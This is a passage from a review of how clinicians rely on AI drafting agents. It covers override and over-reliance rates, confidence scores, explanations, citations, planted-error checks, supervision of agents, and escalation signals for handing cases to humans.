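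A clinician's decision to discard a draft is equally weak evidence that the draft was wrong. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, examined 1,570 drafts at Stanford, of which clinicians used 132 and discarded 1,438. An automated checker found an average of 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft, so clinicians tended to choose the better ones. But it found errors in only 307 drafts, so at least 1,131 of the discarded drafts had no error that it could detect. Clinicians may have rejected many of these for their length or tone, or never opened them. Physicians may also spend longer correcting an AI-drafted reply than they would need to write one, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

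Some errors the checker flagged were also relatively more common in used drafts, including failures to tell a patient to seek more urgent care. This could mean that clinicians catch a wrong name more easily than a missing warning, but the evidence is thin. The difference for missed escalations was 1.1 percentage points, and the used drafts contained only 36 errors, so one or two labels could account for it. The checker's error labels also matched a physician's exactly in only half of the 100 drafts the physician reviewed.

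Some drafts contain errors that could hurt a patient if a clinician accepted the draft without reading it. Mass General Brigham reported that 7 per cent of messages drafted by GPT-4 were unsafe if left unedited. In a small study of emergency discharge notes, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one draft recorded a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed this detail, and the least experienced left it in. One error is far too few to estimate how often physicians miss such errors, but the result is consistent with the effect of experience in the mammography experiment.

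### Stanford's discharge-summary pilot

Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes how researchers there tested MedAgentBrief, an agent that drafts the account of a patient's stay for the discharge summary. From 1 August to 11 October 2025, 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received its drafts by email every morning and could ignore them. In addition to collecting a log, the researchers asked the physicians for feedback on errors and possible harm. The results appeared in JAMA Network Open in May 2026.

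The agent produced 1,274 summaries covering 384 discharges, and physicians used its text in 219 (57 per cent) of those discharges, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. The agent wrote a new draft for each patient every night, so one discharge could have several drafts, and dividing 219 by all 1,274 drafts would give a misleading rate of 17 per cent.

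Physicians gave safety feedback on 100 summaries. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in two. They judged that 88 had no potential for harm if left unedited and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. Physicians gave feedback on 40 per cent of the drafts they used but only 7 per cent of those they didn't, so these results are useful evidence about the drafts they used and much weaker evidence about the rest. The reasons they passed over the agent's text in 165 discharges are largely unknown.

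The omission figure came from physicians' own reports, so it excludes any omissions they missed. TechTarget quotes the paper's finding that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review", but this applies only to the ones physicians noticed. *For the record*, a review of software that writes notes from recorded consultations, explains that omissions are hard to find because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. But not every omission is a fault. In the emergency-department study, physicians writing without AI left out the same items in 21 of 36 notes, which suggests that many were unimportant.

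The summary with the moderate-harm rating said that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It didn't mention that the treatment course was already complete and that the oral drug was meant to prevent an unrelated problem. Two independent investigators decided that the summary posed no risk. They reviewed only summaries with high harm ratings, so their review could lower the estimate of harm but could not detect harm in a summary that a physician had wrongly rated safe.

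Physicians also overestimated the time they saved. Nearly a third thought they saved more than 15 minutes per summary, while the electronic record showed savings of three minutes at best. The Stanford researchers think revising a draft felt like less effort than writing one. Burnout scores fell during the pilot, so the reduced effort may be valuable even if it saves little time.

### Making a log usable

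To interpret its log, a clinic needs the agent's exact proposal and the clinician's final action, each recorded with the time and software version. It should follow the case for a fixed period, such as the 48 hours in the medication-alert study, in case the clinician reverses her decision. It should also record whether she had acted before the proposal arrived.

Asking clinicians to choose from a short list of reasons can separate some of the causes of an override: the proposal was wrong, the action was already done, the record lacked information, the patient preferred something else, or the clinician usually does something different. Voluntary comments cover too few cases. In an earlier Stanford pilot, *An LLM Pipeline to Elevate the Clinician Voice*, only 124 of 783 summaries drew comments. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians assessed 356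 of 7,545 notes. Requiring a reason for every override biases clinicians toward accepting, because accepting becomes quicker. Asking for reasons after a random sample of both overrides and acceptances avoids that bias.

Review time can help identify drafts that clinicians accepted without reading. Sharma and colleagues report that surgeons who could edit drafts spent an average of 27.9 seconds per answer, and 50.2 seconds on the answers they changed. The drafts they left alone therefore took about 21 seconds each, which is long enough to read a short paragraph. If a physician signs a full page in two seconds, she can't have read it. A longer time is only weak evidence that she read it, because she may have been on the phone with the draft open.

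None of this shows whether the final decision was right. To find out, the clinic needs adjudication, in which other clinicians judge a random sample of overrides and acceptances. Two reviewers can each read the record as it stood at the time and decide what they would have done, without seeing what the first clinician did. A third can settle disagreements. The clinic should compare the reviewers' answer with the agent's proposal only after these steps are complete.

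Suppose physicians in the invented clinic accept 880 of 1,000 drafted renewals and override 120. Reviewers examine 220 of the acceptances and find that five proposals were wrong. They also examine 60 of the overrides and find that 40 proposals were wrong and 20 were right. Scaling each sample up to its full group gives these estimates:

| | Accepted | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
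| Proposal wrong | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The over-reliance rate is 20 of 100, or 20 per cent, and the under-reliance rate is 40 of 900, or 4.4 per cent. If the reviewers had looked only at overrides, they would have learned that two thirds were justified but missed the estimated 20 wrong renewals that physicians signed. That estimate is rough because it is based on five errors in a sample of 220. Even if the override figures were exact, the true over-reliance rate could plausibly be from about 8 to 37 per cent.

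The clinic should also break the results down by clinician, case type and software version, because an average can hide large differences. In the kidney-alert study, 40 of the 584 prescribers triggered almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5 per cent of them. The others had an average override rate of 70 per cent. Telling all of them to override less would have suited some much better than others. Small clinics will have too few cases in each group if they split the data too finely, so they should choose a few comparisons in advance.

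### What a falling override rate can mean

Suppose the clinic's override rate drops from 12 to 9 per cent after six months. Managers may conclude that the agent has improved, or that physicians have learned when to trust it. Physicians may also have stopped checking. Each explanation can produce exactly the same override rate:

| Per 1,000 renewals | First month | Agent improved | Physicians learned its strengths | Physicians check less |
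|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 100 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong proposals overridden | 80 | 48 | 80 | 60 |
| Right proposals overridden | 40 | 42 | 10 | 30 |
| Override rate | 12% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Wrong proposals accepted | 20 | 12 | 20 | 40 |
| Over-reliance rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Review time won't distinguish between the last two explanations, because physicians who know the agent well may also work faster. Agreement figures such as those from Utah's renewal pilot don't distinguish between them either.

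The override rate can also fall without any change in the agent or the physicians. Cases may have become easier, or managers may have made the escalation threshold stricter, so that physicians see more correct proposals. Comparing rates within the same case type and threshold setting can reveal this. The rate may also fall because physicians have stopped using the drafts and write their own prescriptions instead, which the clinic can detect by counting prescriptions written outside the agent's queue.

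A clinic can check for over-reliance if it has an independent estimate of how often the agent is wrong. If 10 per cent of proposals are wrong and physicians override only 6 per cent of all proposals, they must have accepted wrong proposals in at least 4 per cent of cases. Their over-reliance rate, the share of wrong proposals they accept, is then at least 40 per cent, even if every override was justified.

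Otherwise, the most important measurement is blinded review of acceptances, repeated over time. In the table, wrong proposals make up 2.3 per cent of acceptances in the first month and 4.4 per cent if physicians check less. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, reviewers would need to judge roughly 1,100 acceptances from each period, which is more than the clinic has in a month.

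Planting known errors in some of the drafts could answer the question sooner, as long as a safeguard stops any of those drafts that a physician signs. About 80 planted errors in each period would give the same chance of detecting a rise in the over-reliance rate from 20 to 40 per cent. The planted errors would have to resemble the agent's real ones, and physicians who know about the test may read more carefully than usual.

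## What changes how much clinicians rely on an AI?

An intervention improves reliance only if it lowers over-reliance without raising under-reliance. Telling physicians to be more careful, for example, will probably make them reject more wrong AI drafts, but also more right ones. A fair test therefore needs both right and wrong advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, the AI's advice was always correct, so the experiment could show that explanations help clinicians accept good advice, but not whether they also help clinicians reject mistakes. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, higher agreement with the AI coincided with lower reported trust, which is a reason not to judge an intervention by a trust questionnaire.

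### Confidence scores

Clinicians can use a confidence score to decide which outputs to check. If the model is well calibrated, they can skim the drafts it scores at 99 per cent and focus on those it scores at 60. But they can then miss errors in high-scoring drafts. Suppose the renewal agent gives high scores to 800 of 1,000 drafts, and 2 per cent of those are wrong. Physicians who stop reading high-scoring drafts will sign 16 wrong ones.

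Clinicians seem to need some signal of when the AI may be wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, participants diagnosed 62.5 per cent of cases correctly when the AI was right and 40.0 per cent when it was wrong. They tended to feel more confident with the AI switched on, whether or not it was right. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that in cases where the AI misled examiners, the examiners were often unsure and the AI's assessments were often unstable. A displayed score might have warned the examiners, but the study did not test one.

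*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in breast cancer care that varied the AI's confidence scores. High scores raised clinicians' trust but led to over-reliance that made their diagnoses less accurate. Low scores reduced trust and slowed decisions. Clinicians also can't tell from a single score whether the patient's record lacks information or the model had little training on similar cases.

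### Did confidence scores cut overrides from 87.64 to 33.29 per cent?

Yu and colleagues' own study used a formula, not decisions by clinicians, to calculate overrides in 6,689 old hospital cases. Its figures are much more impressive, with calculated overrides falling from 87.64 to 33.29 per cent, and to only 1.7 per cent when the AI's confidence was between 90 and 99 per cent.

The cases came from MIMIC-III, a public database of patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. A language model, Qwen 2.5, proposed a diagnosis for each case, stated its confidence and rated the clarity of its own explanation. The formula then combined three numbers:

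Score = *w*₁ × confidence + *w*₂ × similarity + *w*₃ × length

Similarity measured how closely the wording of the AI's diagnosis matched the diagnosis in the patient's record. Length was 1.0 for a diagnosis of 30 to 100 characters and 0.7 for any other. A case counted as an override if its score fell below a threshold. The weights and the threshold depended on how clear the model rated its own explanation.

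For explanations with the highest rating, the formula weighted confidence at 0.50, similarity to the recorded diagnosis at 0.30 and length at 0.20, and the threshold for acceptance was 0.55. It would accept a diagnosis with a confidence value of 0.9, a similarity of only 0.1 and a suitable length, because the score would be 0.45 + 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.68. High confidence goes with few overrides here largely because the formula gives confidence so much weight.

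The fall in overrides from 87.64 per cent came from changing the formula's settings. Yu and colleagues say they penalised wrong acceptances more heavily than overrides when they chose the thresholds, but they don't report how many of the accepted diagnoses were right. Their results therefore don't show that fewer overrides meant better decisions. Clinicians also couldn't use the formula in this form while diagnosing a patient, because it needs the final diagnosis to calculate similarity.

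The article gives the 1.7 per cent figure as 390 of 2,298 cases, which would be 17 per cent. The 390 is probably a misprint for 40, because the two lower confidence bands account for 2,187 of the 2,227 overrides, and the remaining 40 are 1.7 per cent of 2,298. These figures come from this study of heart and circulatory disease, although some web pages attribute them to COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction system. Yu and colleagues plan to compare the formula's results with physicians' real-time overrides, which would be a first step towards testing whether the method affects reliance.

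### Explanations

An explanation should help a clinician reject an output that rests on a bad reason. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of their models as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested how well explanations help clinicians do this in a study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

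The participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. Each saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the prediction. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the age-biased model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. A clinician who understood these heatmaps could have seen that the prediction wasn't based on the lungs.

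| Change from 73.0% baseline accuracy | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss from the biased model (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped a little but clearly didn't solve the problem. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result with 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5 per cent, a further gain that was not statistically significant.

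Language models can give explanations in words, which are easier to read than a heatmap. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The output was either a plain answer, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group with step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI and 7.2 above the group with plain answers.

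Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians spot errors. Their figures on how often radiologists followed the AI's diagnosis (or its first choice, for the lists) support this only in part:

| | Plain answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |
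| Followed a right diagnosis with a correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses far less often than those who saw lists, but about as often as those who saw a plain answer. Compared with a plain answer, the reasoning did not reduce over-reliance, though it may have reduced under-reliance. Radiologists also followed 94 per cent of the right diagnoses that came with wrong reasoning, so flaws in the reasoning did little to deter them.

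Part of the accuracy gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a plain answer. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. The over-reliance figures depend on very few cases, because the reasoning group saw only four wrong diagnoses.

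The poor result for lists is more surprising, because physicians learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. But in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list, so some radiologists may have trusted the order.

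### Citations

Citations give a clinician something outside the AI to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested citations with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answer and sources from CORA, an agentic search tool. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

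Because the physicians answered first, Chanda and colleagues could calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Both were about 64 per cent overall, but they changed sharply with how the physicians judged the citations:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
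| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Clinicians under-relied less and over-relied more when a citation seemed to support the answer. Such citations were still a useful sign of accuracy. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9 per cent of the time when at least two of them found a supporting citation, and 65.8 per cent of the time otherwise. Because well-cited answers are usually right, the wrong ones are hard to catch.

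The comparison can't show that citations caused the difference, because the researchers did not randomly vary them. A physician who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably. The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions. A trial could test the effect of citations by showing physicians the same answers with and without them.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

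Asking clinicians to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's answer gives them something to compare it with, and this reduced over-reliance in the experiments that Karraz and Shahin cite. However, *Who Does What?* cites work in which cognitive forcing, the general name for designs that make people stop and think, made automation bias worse.

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the physicians committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, but 15 of 23 still abandoned a correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Committing first therefore doesn't always prevent over-reliance. The study can't show whether it helped, because no group saw CORA's answer immediately.

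Committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's advice can also make clinicians more likely to under-rely on it. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), however, physicians in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues diagnosed better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion. A small study, *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), found no significant difference in trust scores between clinicians who saw the AI first and those who worked alone first. Neither average performance nor trust scores show whether the order changed how often clinicians followed wrong advice.

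The more accurate a clinician's first judgement is, the more useful it is for checking an AI's advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians without AI advice chose an optimal treatment in only 106 of 225 decisions (47.1 per cent). In cases this difficult, a physician's disagreement with the AI is weak evidence that the AI is wrong. A colleague's opinion may be a better check than the physician's own first answer.

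A warning takes clinicians less time than making a full decision before they see the AI's advice. The cue in Qazi and colleagues' second trial raised physicians' overall scores, although they may still have rejected some correct advice.

### Training on known weaknesses

The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial were still susceptible to planted errors after general training on AI. Training on a particular agent's weaknesses has the narrower aim of telling clinicians which cases to check.

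Suppose reviewers in the invented clinic study 1,000 renewals and find that physicians signed 20 of the agent's 100 wrong drafts. Fifteen of those 20 patients had started a medicine at another clinic. So had 135 other patients, whose drafts were correct or whose errors the physicians caught. If physicians asked all 150 patients about new medicines, they could catch up to 15 more errors and cut over-reliance from 20 to 5 per cent of wrong drafts. They could treat the other 850 drafts as before, so under-reliance need not rise. A general warning would spread the same effort over all 1,000 drafts.

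Training that gives only overall accuracy may make clinicians less careful. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, one doctor said that a briefing on an AI's high sensitivity had reassured her that X-rays it reported as normal were most likely normal. She may well have been right, but the same reassurance could stop a doctor from looking for the rare abnormality that the AI misses.

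A convincing test would randomly assign clinicians to targeted training, general training or none. It would measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately on cases inside and outside the known weakness. Cases outside the weakness matter because clinicians who learn that an agent is bad at interactions may assume it is good at everything else. The clinic would also have to repeat the analysis after software updates, which can fix one weakness and introduce another.

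### Feedback on past decisions

A physician who overrides a draft rarely finds out whether she was right. The clinic could give her that feedback from the blinded reviews it already needs to measure reliance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* lists feedback on the system's performance among the features that influenced trust in 11 studies where trust matched the AI's competence. The list also includes explanations and confidence signals, so the review does not isolate the effect of feedback.

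Giving clinicians feedback only on their overrides could lead them to accept too many incorrect drafts. In the clinic's earlier review, clinicians rejected a correct draft in 20 of 60 overrides. A physician who hears only about these mistakes will learn to override less, because nobody tells her about the incorrect drafts she signed. She also needs feedback on a sample of the drafts she accepted.

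Small numbers also make it hard to compare physicians. If ten physicians share those 60 reviewed overrides equally, each has six. A physician with three mistakes may be no worse than one with a single mistake, so a ranking would mostly reflect luck. The clinic can learn more by discussing individual cases, or by pooling results to find types of case that most of its physicians misjudge.

### Planted errors as practice

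Planted errors can change reliance as well as measure it. When an agent is nearly always right, clinicians have little reason to keep checking. In a focus group for *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), one psychiatrist said of AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations, "It's a good thing that it does not work 100% accurately," because people would otherwise over-rely on it after ten or twenty sessions. This was a prediction from someone who had just used a scribe for the first time, but the mammography experiment, which began with ten correct suggestions, gives some reason to take it seriously.

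Planting errors in the agent's drafts would keep clinicians aware that it can fail, but would also make it seem less accurate than it is. Suppose an agent makes ten real errors in 1,000 drafts and physicians accept four of them. If planting errors cuts that to two, two more patients avoid a wrong renewal. But if physicians also become one percentage point more likely to reject a correct draft, they will reject about ten more correct drafts. This may be worthwhile if a wrong rejection wastes a few minutes and a wrong renewal can cause a seizure. It would not be worthwhile for urgent treatment, where a delay can be as harmful as an error.

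The clinic can limit this distortion by telling each physician immediately afterwards which errors it planted, so that she can ignore them when judging the agent. Simulation avoids putting false drafts in a live queue. *Human-Clinical AI Agent Collaboration* (Kadem and Al-Khazraji, 2025) proposes simulated clinics where researchers could observe how people work with agents without exposing patients to harm. Clinicians may be more alert in a simulation than at the end of a long shift, so a good result would still need to be confirmed in real work.

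### Supervising an agent that has already acted

All these interventions help a clinician judge a proposal, but an agent may have taken several actions before she looks. The renewal agent could update a medicine list, message the patient, send a prescription and book a blood test. If it entered the wrong dose at the start, the prescription may match the record because both contain the same error.

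*Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* argues that supervising an agent means governing a workflow. The agent's output may depend on hundreds of intermediate steps that the user never sees. Clinicians raised related concerns in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany. One nurse welcomed automatic coordination but wanted to know what the agent had done and where it had made changes. Most of the interviewees' comments on agents were expectations, so they show what clinicians think they would need rather than what they do in practice.

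A list of completed actions helps only if the clinician can still correct them, so she also needs to know what the agent will do next. *From chat to act* recommends that agents explain what they have done and announce their next steps, so that users can catch problems early. Software developers, who have more experience with agents, often intervene while an agent is working. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 69.2 per cent of the software practitioners surveyed reported interrupting, redirecting or stopping an agent when necessary. The study cites earlier work in which users preferred to confirm intermediate steps, because an early error can spread through the rest of the task and force a restart.

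Confirming every step would cancel much of the time an agent saves. One developer complained that following an agent too closely turned him from a user of AI into "more of a maintainer of AI". The German clinicians expected the same problem. A nurse said that work "doesn't really go away" but shifts towards watching the system, and another worried that she would never feel finished while it ran in the background. It may be more practical for the agent to ask for approval only before actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending the prescription, and to prepare the rest on its own.

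Supervising an AI scribe can also change how clinicians behave during a consultation. In Bokhari and colleagues' study, eight psychiatrists in Dubai used a scribe in simulated consultations. One began to say aloud that a patient was fidgeting so that the scribe would record it. Others valued notes that marked parts of the assessment, such as the patient's forensic history, as "not done". These labels could help clinicians notice omissions, which are the errors they find hardest to notice. But the scribe also invented findings, such as a euphoric mood in a patient who was not euphoric. Psychiatrists therefore have to check the note while they still remember the consultation.

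Finally, clinicians need to know when an agent will stop. Interviewees in the German study wanted explicit rules for what an agent may do alone, what requires approval and when a person must step in. Developers set some of these limits before the agent starts. One participant in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) kept a list of things the agent must never delete. A similar rule could forbid the renewal agent to change a dose. Kadem and Al-Khazraji also propose that an agent disengage when it detects the clinician is no longer paying enough attention. This could prevent some over-reliance, but only if another clinician is available to take over the case.

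## Which signals tell an AI agent to hand a case to a human?

An agent can hand over a case because a rule requires it or because a score suggests that its answer may be wrong. The agent should apply the rules first, so that no score can override them.

### Rules that apply whatever the confidence

Suppose the invented clinic writes four rules for its renewal agent. The agent must escalate any request for an excluded drug, such as an opioid. It needs a clinician's approval before any action that is hard to reverse, such as telling a patient to stop a medicine. If the record lacks a fact the agent needs, such as the current dose, the agent must stop and find out. It must escalate at once if the patient mentions a red-flag symptom (one that can signal an emergency), such as chest pain.

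The rules on drugs and actions are the easiest to enforce, because ordinary software can compare a drug code with a list and block the order even when the language model fails to follow its instructions. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, include such "permission gates" among the safeguards for agents in general. Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, likewise want agents to act only within preset safety boundaries and institutional policies.

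Rules about symptoms and missing facts are harder to apply, because the agent has to detect both from free text. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, tested agents on 400 synthetic episodes, including refill requests, patient messages and nurse-line calls. Each scenario came in five versions: complete, with a key fact missing, with an outdated summary, with a contradiction, or with a warning sign that arrived late. The right action depended on the version. For one refill request, the agent should answer if the record is complete, ask a question if the dose is missing, and escalate if the patient later reports symptoms of too much thyroid hormone.

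The five models, all small ones that anyone can download, had a checklist of these problems to look for, but still missed between 32 and 97 per cent of the escalations they should have made. The best of them chose an acceptable action in 97 per cent of the complete episodes, but in only 78 per cent of those with a contradiction and 69 per cent of those with a missing fact. Another model correctly named the thyroid symptoms in its reasoning, then asked a question instead of escalating. The checklist reduced the share of required escalations that this model caught from 64 to 52 per cent.

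Zheng and colleagues then added simple text-search rules for contradictions, missing facts and red-flag symptoms, and combined them with the model's stated confidence. Missed escalations fell to between 12 and 24 per cent, while the system escalated 7 to 17 per cent of the cases that did not need it. The rules did at least as well without the confidence score, and a policy based on confidence alone brought no improvement.

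These results overstate how well the rules work, because the researchers knew the scenarios when they chose the search phrases. When they reworded 30 of those phrases, the rules caught none of the new versions. A rule that looked for "shortness of breath" missed "dyspnea", the medical term for it. Another rule, meant to catch a numb arm, fired on "pharmacy, lot number", which contains the letters "arm" and "numb". Software that compares meanings recognised nine of ten reworded red flags but only three of ten reworded mentions of missing information. A single author also decided which action was right in each episode, and no clinician checked those decisions.

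A clinic should therefore base its rules on coded fields where it can, and test any text rules on its own patients' messages. Coded fields can be incomplete too. The tramadol in the earlier example would not trigger an interaction rule until somebody entered it in the record.

### Token probability, stated confidence and agreement

Rules can't cover every possible error, so most proposals add a score. In an example from *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a model diagnoses appendicitis in a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and three methods score that answer differently.

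| Signal | Where the number comes from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Average of 0.3204, 0.9722 and 0.9999 | 76% |
| Agreement | 10 of 15 repeated answers were appendicitis | 67% |
| Self-reported confidence | The model's own estimate, after an analysis | 60% |

With a threshold of 70 per cent, the agent would complete this case itself if it relied on token probability, but would escalate it to a human if it relied on either of the other scores.

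A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each. Here it wrote "append", "icit" and "is". Only the first piece involved a real choice, since a diagnosis that starts with "append" can hardly continue in any other way, and the two easy pieces pull the average up. *EVADE* (2026), which describes a diagnostic agent, uses the geometric mean instead:

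(0.3204 × 0.9722 × 0.9999)^(1/3) = 0.68

Simply multiplying the token probabilities gives 0.31, the probability that the model writes exactly this word. Some of the remaining probability may go to other wordings of the same diagnosis, such as "acute appendicitis". Token probability measures how predictable the wording is, which is only loosely related to whether the patient has appendicitis.

Self-reported confidence is easier to obtain than token probability. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that it works with commercial models that don't reveal their token probabilities. But the model generates the number as text, just as it generates its answer. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the models' average stated confidence was between 0.83 and 0.95 and barely differed between right and wrong decisions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that earlier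 studies disagree on whether self-reported confidence is better or worse than token probability, and that the ranking can change with the method of comparison even when the answers are the same.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the threshold of 0.90 applied to agreement across repeated runs of the whole case, which distinguished right diagnoses from wrong ones better than the alternatives. A randomly chosen right diagnosis had a higher agreement score than a randomly chosen wrong one 86 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure was 79 per cent for hedging words in the agent's reasoning and 75 per cent for token probability. Diagnoses were no more likely to be right when they came with reasoning that contained many medical terms.

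Measuring agreement across five runs takes about five times the computing of a single run, but more runs catch more errors. At the same threshold, Zhang and colleagues found seven wrong diagnoses among the accepted cases with three runs, three with five runs and one with ten. The score also depends on the software that decides whether two diagnoses mean the same thing. Replacing that software raised the share of accepted cases from 63 to 74 per cent at a threshold of 0.85, without making the accepted diagnoses more accurate. A hospital therefore can't copy another hospital's threshold unless it copies the whole configuration.

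Outside medicine, the advantage of agreement is less clear. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement with self-reported confidence and a form of token probability on 50 difficult science questions. Agreement correlated most strongly with correctness, but the correlation was only 0.31, and the sample was too small to tell whether any of the three was better than the others. None was reliable enough to use alone.

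### Checking the evidence instead of the answer

A different approach is to check whether the agent has collected enough evidence to support any diagnosis, regardless of its answer. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at West China Hospital in Chengdu tested this on 1,605 recorded cases. Their agent used a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. In most of the cases, the agent questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and settled on a diagnosis.

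At that point the software masked the diagnosis and the agent's reasoning. It kept the patient's history, the examination findings, and the laboratory and imaging results. The same model then rated this evidence on five levels, from "Not sufficient at all" to "Fully sufficient". Instead of letting it write an answer, the researchers read the probability it gave to each level. They corrected these for the model's general preference for some levels, which they had measured with blank inputs, and took a weighted average:

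Score = 0 × *p*₁ + 0.25 × *p*₂ + 0.5 × *p*₃ + 0.75 × *p*₄ + 1 × *p*₅

If the five probabilities are 0, 0.02, 0.08, 0.30 and 0.60, the score is 0.87. The masking is meant to stop a persuasive argument for a wrong diagnosis from making insufficient evidence look adequate.

On the main benchmark of 551 patients with common acute conditions, the agent's diagnosis was right in 84 per cent of cases. In the half with the highest evidence scores, it was right in 98.91 per cent, with about three wrong diagnoses in 276 patients. In the half with the highest token probability, it was right in 89.82 per cent, with about 28 wrong in 275. Agreement across five runs matched the evidence check at 98.91 per cent, but the evidence check needed about 80 per cent less computing. Escalating the half with the lower evidence scores would catch 85 of the 88 wrong diagnoses. By the measures in the first section,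 that is a sensitivity of 97 per cent and a precision of about 31 per cent.

The researchers also asked the model to rate, from 0 to 1, how sufficient the same masked evidence was. It gave more than 60 per cent of the cases either 1.0 or 0.95. A clinic that wants to accept the top half then has to choose at random among many tied cases. Depending on how the ties fell, the agent could complete between 40 and 60 per cent of cases at 98 per cent accuracy. According to Qiu and colleagues, models' confidence in their own diagnoses often clusters at the same two values. The five-level score avoided ties by giving each of the 551 cases a different value.

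The results were weaker in the other groups. Qiu and colleagues required an accuracy of at least 95 per cent among accepted cases, with a margin for chance that the next section explains. If one run of the agent failed this test, they tried five runs, and if that failed too, they sent all cases to clinicians. They simulated the procedure 200 times for each group.

| Cases | Number | Right overall | Right in top-scoring half | Usual outcome |
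|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common acute conditions | 551 | 84.0% | 98.9% | One run was enough |
| Acute abdominal pain | 599 | 81.5% | 96.7% | Five runs needed |
| Difficult cases from many specialties | 274 | 48.2% | 55.5% | All to clinicians |
| Liver cancer | 181 | 92.3% | 98.9% | All to clinicians |

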